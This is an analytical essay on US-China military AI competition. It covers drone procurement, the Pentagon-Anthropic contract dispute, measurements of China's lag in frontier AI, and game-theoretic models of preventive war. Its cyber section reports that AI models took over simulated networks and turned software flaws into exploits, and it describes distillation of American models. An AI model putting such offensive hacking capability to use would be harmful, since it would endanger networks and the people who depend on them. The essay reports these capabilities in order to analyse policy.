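The last row comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Congress Approves FY 2026 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) and from House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*. Part of its 28 percent increase replaces one-time money with regular money, so the figure overstates any arms-race growth. The second row may be the best guide to what the military can spend if reconciliation fails. Its 9 percent growth before inflation would fall short of Wallace's threshold. Coons expects a final total nearer $1 trillion, which would mean even less growth.

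The rivalry meets some parts of Wallace's definition of an arms race. Scharre accepted in 2021 that the United States and China arguably had comparable capabilities and interdependent defence policies, and neither point has weakened since. But the two countries do not show simultaneous abnormal growth in military spending, because the official Chinese figures are too low to qualify and the American surge is only a proposal. Wallace also smoothed growth rates over time, so a single exceptional year would count for less than its headline figure.

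Competition with China is also probably not the main cause of the American increase. Senate appropriators name China first among the adversaries they want to deter, but they also name Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon wants $47 billion of reconciliation money for munitions, largely to rebuild stocks after the war with Iran and weapons transfers to Ukraine. Wallace's definition therefore does not yet apply, though an American surge lasting several years would come closer, especially if China responded with its own.

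### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's record on cheap drones is weaker than its budget requests suggest. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator in August 2023, she promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Press reports at the end of that period put deliveries in the hundreds. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then took over the effort, and officials have disclosed little about its progress since.

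A second programme has clearer targets. In December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion purchase of about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years. It expected tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. This purchase shares the name Drone Dominance with the far larger $53.6 billion request.

The average price is about $2,900, roughly eight times that of an ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone. At its 2026 rate, Ukraine makes as many drones and other robotic systems as the order covers in about three weeks. The order would still be a big improvement on Replicator, and American units in peacetime do not lose drones every day as Ukrainian units do.

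The two-year schedule is a bigger problem than the total. If the Army bought a single design and countermeasures came as quickly as in Ukraine, the enemy could be able to counter it before the last delivery. The Pentagon seems to understand this. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, told reporters that drones now change within weeks and that DAWG would not pick one design and "procure it forever". DAWG is requesting research money, which it can use to buy small lots that can differ in design.

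This approach makes drones less likely to go out of date, but it conflicts with mass production, which keeps costs down by making the same thing many times. Ukraine and Russia both combined frequent changes with high volume, but they were at war and could see at once which changes worked. The United States would lack that evidence when deciding whether a design was good enough.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has set much higher targets. In October 2026 he spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that he wanted about $50 billion through reconciliation and treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion request. The two sums are probably much the same money, since the $53.6 billion was also a reconciliation request. Hegseth's figure for "this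 year" also exceeds the Army's plan for 2026, unless he meant the fiscal year that had begun two weeks earlier.

Buying many drones would not be enough to make them useful against China, because most small drones cannot cross the Taiwan Strait. Units would need to have them in Taiwan or on nearby islands before a war began. Moving them there and keeping them supplied may be harder than making them, so the $13.5 billion for logistics may matter more than its place in a drone budget suggests.

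### Orders to remove delays

Hegseth has blamed many of the delays on the Pentagon's own rules. His AI strategy of January 2026 called for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that could waive internal requirements but not laws. In July he put a single manager in charge of both drones and defences against them, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*.

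On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. The command would buy equipment as well as use it, so that operators could work directly with engineers and companies. Ukrainian brigades already work in much the same way.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will try out the new way of buying weapons. The idea has support in Congress. In June, senators had proposed a similar command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Pentagon has allowed a year to set up an organisation meant to adapt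 in weeks. That may be quick for a new military command, and the wait would hardly matter if the command then worked well for decades, but it would matter in a war that began before 2028.

Hegseth also announced new military specialities so that soldiers could build careers in autonomous systems. Adoption capacity depends on such careers, because soldiers' skill with drones is of little use if their next posting doesn't involve drones. A similar problem arose in the Army that month. Lawrence (2026), in *Lawmakers with 'deep concerns' press Army leadership*, reports that the Army was ending the specialised drone mission of a battalion that had drawn on lessons from Ukraine. The battalion would return to its main task as airborne infantry after an exercise in Germany. Four members of Congress from both parties objected. The decision fits Horowitz's argument that an innovation struggles when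 it competes with what a unit sees as its central task, although the Army may have had other reasons.

Congress also slows the Pentagon down, sometimes deliberately. Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026) reports that appropriators refused the Army's request for "agile" acquisition funding in their fiscal 2026 bill. The Army had wanted broader budget lines so that it could move money between types of drone without asking Congress each time. Legislators lose some control over spending when they grant such freedom. They also worry that the Pentagon has not taken advantage of the flexible powers they gave it over the past few years, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

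### The dispute with Anthropic

Software should be the easiest military AI to field, because a new model can reach thousands of users without a factory. But the best models come from companies with mostly civilian customers, and these companies can refuse the military's terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was soon in use on classified networks. Anthropic ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

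Pentagon officials argued that the law and the elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for classified work.

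Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. For a time, military users could not be sure they would be allowed to keep their software.

The dispute shows how politics can interrupt adoption, but not how much time the Pentagon lost. Maven was reportedly still running Claude when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order. Replacing Claude would take longer than signing a contract with OpenAI, because engineers would have to connect another model to classified systems, get security approval and retest the tools they had built around Claude. Users would also have to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

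Some delay might also have been worth accepting. If Anthropic was right about the reliability of its models, its restrictions kept the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that might attack the wrong target; otherwise, they denied the military a useful capability. An exercise against realistic decoys and jamming could help settle that question, but it could not resolve the two sides' dispute over who had the authority to decide.

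## How far China trails in frontier AI, and what that means for its military

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make them, and most tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. The gap matters to the American and Chinese militaries because both rely on models that companies train.

### Measurements of the gap

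Epoch AI, a research group, combines AI models' scores on many tests into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched the overall capability of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In hacking tests it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

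In July, some observers thought the gap had almost closed. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the gap could narrow to "weeks".

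A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, but Kimi K3 managed none.

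Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, which implies a lag of about four months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since its July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). That study put the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

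### How a test score becomes a number of months

CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance.

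Converting a gap in points into months is harder, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models score 100 in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and a Chinese model scores 112 in October. The lag is five months if counted from the May model, which the Chinese model beats, but only one month if counted from the September model, which has a higher score. A straight line through the American scores reaches 112 in late May, for a lag of just over four months. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 describes all three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the straight line.

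The choice can change real estimates considerably. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had been eight index points and four months behind on average since January. But Epoch AI also estimates that the top of its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months. Both figures could be right, because when a leading company makes a big jump, a follower falls many points behind even if it matches the model that led the index a few weeks earlier.

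### Why the tests disagree

The size of the gap also depends on the task. These are some of CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in published software | 81% | 74% |
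| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't show much difference between them. Averaging many such tests makes the gap look small. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June as 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

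Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing the results and kept PortBench private so that no developer could train on the answers. But its tests cover only hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so an army that wants to translate captured documents might notice a much smaller gap, or none.

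Comparisons of released models also leave out the models companies haven't released. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, says that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched an American model about two months after the American model's release in February 2026. By then Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos model internally, so the commenter put the true gap at about six months. This is a rough guess, because Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

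### How Chinese companies catch up

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capability into a homegrown part (its own chips, researchers and data) and a part that comes from the United States (smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from abroad and the use of American models).

Open-weight models let a company start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. Most of the strongest are now Chinese, but American companies publish some too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. Published research also spreads methods, and China leads the world in AI publications, according to Caixin Global.

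A company can pay to use a closed model even though it cannot download it. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers independently. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies have distilled American models.

Distillation can transfer only what appears in the answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that this limit might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American companies block many hacking requests, so a distiller would receive few good examples to copy. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks only three months later, so if this limit did hold K3 back, Moonshot overcame it quickly.

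Chips are the most expensive ingredient of frontier AI. The United States restricts exports of the best ones to China, though in December 2025 it created a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200. Some chips arrive illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad.

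If much of China's progress comes from American models, Chinese companies would find it easier to follow than to overtake. Tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies might catch up, or they might slow down too because they would have less to copy.

### What could widen the gap

American companies may be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

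When progress is twice as fast, a four-month lag means twice as large a gap in capability. Some theorists expect the lead to compound, though that depends partly on whether Chinese companies get similar help from their own models.

New export rules could slow Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power.

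Less frequent releases would widen Moonshot's average lag behind American companies. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind at release and American companies keep improving steadily. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release once a year, it grows from four months to 16 and averages ten. Other Chinese companies might release better models in the meantime, which would shrink the national gap. But with less computing power, each new model might also start further behind.

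China is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more Chinese chips, and Z.ai reportedly uses Huawei chips for training. But Stewart cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions.

### What the Chinese military has requested

McFaul and Bresnick give the clearest public evidence that the PLA wants to use commercial language models. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber-operations training system that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". DeepSeek had released R1, its best-known model, only two months earlier. In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract key facts, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request concerned "psychological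 attack" and propaganda.

The PLA also asked for American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025 a research laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. It planned to use them with DeepSeek and Alibaba models to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. A July 2025 request was for a server with H20s, a less powerful chip, to run simulations.

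Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, counters that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Nvidia profits from sales to China, but some of the evidence supports him. Many of the documents require Chinese technology. The PLA may never have received the American chips it asked for, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that they cannot tell how many it uses.

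Huang may be right that China could build its military without Nvidia, but the requests show that some PLA units still want Nvidia's chips. A military could ban foreign chips from its weapons and still want them in its laboratories, where a hidden flaw would do less damage.

The quantities also suggest that the PLA depends on civilian companies for its models. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Sixteen H100s running at full speed, at roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second each, would need almost eight years for that, but they are enough to run or adapt a model that someone else has trained. Export controls are unlikely to stop a laboratory from acquiring 16 chips if smugglers can move $3 billion worth. They are more likely to slow the companies that train the models, which McFaul and Bresnick think would eventually hamper the PLA too.

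### From a better model to a stronger military

A lead in models does not automatically give a military better weapons or decisions, because integration, testing and training take time. Suppose the United States has a new model six months before China does but needs two years for this work, while China needs 15 months. China would field the capability three months earlier.

Nobody has published reliable figures on how long integration takes in either country, but the first integration probably takes the longest. Once a command system can accept a language model, its operators can swap in a newer one much faster, so a lead in models would matter more. But a careful military would have to test each replacement, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves little time for that.

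Many military tasks may not need the newest model. The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many as the larger model. If a small model translates well enough, a better one adds little, and the quality of the documents matters more. General models also cannot replace the scarce recordings that the PLA is trying to collect for recognising submarines and American radars.

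### Cyber-operations

A better model probably gives a military advantage fastest in hacking. The model works directly on computers, so nobody has to build a drone or fit software to a radar. An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the target's network and get a clear result within hours.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that in AISI's tests Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. Each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could complete the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so.

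The simulated networks had no human defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how an attack on a well-guarded military system would go. The PLA had skilled hackers long before it had language models, so at $42 an attack, a model may matter most by letting them try many more targets at once, including ports, railways and power companies that an army relies on but does not protect.

A lead in hacking models also helps defence, because the country that gets the best model first can use it to find and repair its own weak points. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If Chinese models catch up after four months and an American power company needs six months to repair its systems, the company is exposed for two months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models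 in 2027.

Unreleased models could give a government an advantage that is easier to keep secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods. According to Martin, Anthropic then said it would stop all customers from using Claude to break encryption.

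An intelligence agency could exploit such a weakness until its rivals found it or changed their encryption. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so a Chinese company with a comparable model might find some too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027. The move could take nearly seven months from the announcement, about as long as Chinese models have typically taken to catch up.

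## Whether short-lived leads make war more likely

A country with a few months' lead in military AI might attack before the lead runs out. The country behind might attack first because it fears what the leader will do with its advantage. Or both might decide that a small, brief lead is not worth a war. Their choice depends on how much the lead changes each side's chance of winning, how long the change lasts and how much a war would destroy.

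### Why a shift in power can lead to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Such wars are puzzling because fighting harms both sides, so some deal should leave both better off than war would. Fearon argues that the deal may depend on a promise that nobody can enforce.

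Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the model. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, but war would permanently destroy 20 percent of its value. Each state therefore expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year from fighting. If they stay at peace, each can have 0.4 and they can divide the remaining 0.2, which a war would have destroyed.

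The deal can break down if one state is getting stronger. The rising state would like to promise that it won't demand more later, but once it is strong enough, it will have every reason to break that promise. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

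In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the First World War, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear of Russian growth made German leaders more willing to risk war.

### A small shift and a large one

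In Powell's model, a patient state prefers war to a worsening peace if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Δ is the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the share of the value that war destroys. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states together save by avoiding war. If war destroys 20 percent of the value, Δ has to be more than 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

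The table applies this to a small and a large shift. The declining state makes the offers and gives its rival just enough to keep the peace.

| | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning | Rises from 50% to 60% | Rises from 50% to 90% |
| Rival's share after the shift | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year |
| What the declining state keeps if it waits | 0.52 a year | 0.28 a year |
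| What it can expect from fighting now | 0.40 a year | 0.40 a year |
| Better choice | Wait | Fight |

Fearon and Powell both assume that the rival keeps its new strength permanently. If the rival's lead will soon end, the weaker state has much less reason to attack. Suppose the rival's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, then returns to 50 percent after six months. Over ten years, the weaker state would get 4 units from fighting before the rise. If it waits, it gets 0.28 units a year for those six months and 0.6 a year after that, or about 5.8 in total. Fighting would be the better choice only if the rival's lead lasted more than six of the ten years.

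The leader, by contrast, faces a large and lasting shift against it, because its chance of winning is about to fall from 90 percent to 50. Fighting at once gives it an expected 0.72 a year, or 7.2 over ten years. Even if the weaker state conceded the whole territory for the six months of the lead, the leader could expect only about 6.2 from peace. So a brief lead, though reassuring to the follower, gives the leader a reason to attack before the lead ends. If the lead raised the leader's chance of winning only to 60 percent, however, fighting would bring 4.8 and the leader would do better to wait.

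These calculations assume that the leader cannot use its six months to make a permanent gain without a war, for instance by seizing an undefended island. They also assume that states care only about territory. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and expected to lose it, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. The American arsenal was small at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack abhorrent.

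Most of the AI systems in use today seem unlikely to shift the odds by 25 points. Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones helped it to recover the Kursk region but did not bring it close to winning the war in Ukraine. A four-month lead in language models would probably matter less. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured such effects for a war between the United States and China.

The judgement would change if one country's AI began to improve itself and its lead compounded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. That conclusion depends on the winner gaining an overwhelming advantage. If its rival could copy the system within months, the two states would have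 less reason to fight.

### The advantage of striking first

A surprise attack can shift the odds of winning within hours. Suppose each side has a 65 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35 percent chance if the other side does. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first and gain those 30 percentage points. In Powell's model, no peaceful deal is stable once this gap exceeds the same 25-point threshold.

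Cyber-weapons may create short-lived advantages because they tend to work best once. An attacker that knows of a flaw in the other side's command network can exploit it on the first day of a war, but the defender will start to repair the flaw as soon as it notices the attack. The attacker could also lose the advantage in peacetime if a routine software update happened to fix the flaw.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. Fearon thinks such advantages do more harm by shrinking the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes a misjudgment in a crisis more likely to lead to war.

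### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons raise d, the share of what the two sides value that war destroys. If a war would destroy half of it, preventive war is worthwhile in the model only if Δ is more than 1. That is impossible, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points.

A war between the United States and China might stay conventional, but even a modest risk of escalation makes war harder to justify. If there is a 10 percent chance of a nuclear exchange that destroys everything, and the war otherwise destroys 20 percent, the expected loss is 28 percent. The shift needed to justify war then rises from 25 to 39 points.

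In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not let a country safely invade a nuclear power. AGI usually means AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if a country with far better drones won every battle against a nuclear power, the loser could still destroy some of the winner's cities.

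This protection is weaker for territory outside a nuclear power's borders. Azerbaijan, an early adopter of drones, used them to help conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese leaders might believe they could win a similarly limited war there before the United States was willing to risk nuclear escalation. A temporary advantage could therefore tempt them to attack Taiwan, even though it would be useless for conquering the United States.

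Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even with weaker conventional forces. This makes the value of a military lead harder to predict, because China and the United States may each think the other cares less about Taiwan. Fearon also expects AI to favour defenders on the battlefield, since attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. The same should apply to ships crossing a strait, although the defender needs enough missiles and drones in place before the attack.

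### Finding missile submarines

A short-lived lead would be most dangerous if it let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. Submarines are central to this danger because they hide nuclear missiles at sea, so that a country can retaliate after losing its missiles on land. AI might help find submarines by picking out faint patterns in data from many underwater sensors, and the PLA has asked for such tools.

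Better detection would not be enough for a disarming strike. Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea and its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. For a 95 percent chance of sinking all six, the rival would need a success rate of just over 99 percent against each one. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a single fault in the sensor network could save several submarines at once.

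The attacker would also have to destroy mobile missiles on land, bombers and any hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse such an operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Tests on recorded submarine noise would leave out any decoys and tactics the other side had held back for a war.

The defender can respond in many ways, such as using decoys, changing its patrol routes or moving weapons to places the attacker's sensors do not cover. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where hostile navies could not follow. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared that American missile defences would weaken its deterrent.

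Timing is still a problem because a navy can update detection software in months, while a new class of submarine takes many years to design and build. Decoys and new patrol routes would be quicker, but a country that suddenly learned its rival could follow its submarines might not trust these measures. It might put its missiles on higher alert or give commanders permission to launch sooner. Either step would make its retaliation more certain but would also raise the risk of accidental war.

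Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a mistaken belief could be just as dangerous. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely even if detection improves. He worries more about a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side might fear that the other is about to strike.

### Hidden and outdated capabilities

The bargaining model so far assumes that both sides know the odds, but they often do not, and each has reasons to keep its newest systems secret. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining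 its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

Such disagreements can make a deal impossible. If war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, the two sides will demand more than there is to divide once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent. In 1904 the estimates added up to 140 percent, if "almost certainly" meant 90 percent to the Russians.

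Fast-changing technology makes such misjudgements more likely. An accurate intelligence report on last winter's drones may be out of date because the force has since changed its radios, software and tactics. A country could count every Chinese or American drone correctly and still not know how many would get past the latest jammers. Both sides may also have good reason for optimism, because each knows about its own newest systems but only about its rival's older ones.

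Not knowing a rival's capabilities can also make leaders cautious. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, argues that no country can be justifiably confident of winning, since it cannot know what its rival has developed or stolen. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had access to important American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. On this view, the danger comes when the uncertainty ends and one side concludes that it is losing. Fearon likewise thinks fear of hidden cyber-attacks could discourage aggression a little, because a general who does not trust his own networks will hesitate to start a complicated operation.

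This reassurance depends on leaders recognizing how little they know, which Russia's leaders did not do in 1904, when war with Japan began. A leader who relies on AI for advice may also receive a precise estimate of the odds based on old data and mistake its precision for accuracy.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives as the main danger. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could help both sides understand the risks better. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the race's speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. They disagree partly about whether rivals in a hurry would ever be transparent.

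### Speed and skipped tests

Competition can cause a war that neither side has decided to start. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares automated warfare to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within milliseconds. Interactions between trading programs have contributed to "flash crashes", when prices swing violently before people can react. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that stop trading if prices move too quickly. No regulator can stop two armies this way, so they would have to agree on limits themselves.

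Slow decisions may have helped prevent a larger war in the past. Kempkey and colleagues note that no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They attribute this to how the rivals managed the risk, sometimes only barely, with the help of direct communication and hours to make decisions. If automated systems began to exchange fire within minutes, political leaders might have to stop a battle they did not yet understand.

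Scharre also expects that a race to field new systems would shorten testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor can lose lift. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused an Osprey to crash, killing 19 service members. It was one of four crashes during the aircraft's development, which killed 30 people in total. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

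The Osprey is good evidence that haste can cause deaths, but the haste came from a budget deadline, not a foreign rival. Armed forces also accept many accidents in normal times. Accidents accounted for almost a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. An arms race would add to existing pressures.

Testing takes up a larger share of an advantage when the advantage is short-lived. If a new drone program works for six months before the enemy finds an answer, three months of tests use up half of its useful life. For an aircraft that serves for 25 years, three months is one percent. Skipping some tests may be sensible for a cheap drone, since the worst likely result is a lost drone or a missed target. It is more dangerous for early-warning software, because a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch.

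### Models of a race for AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

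A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given what the others choose.

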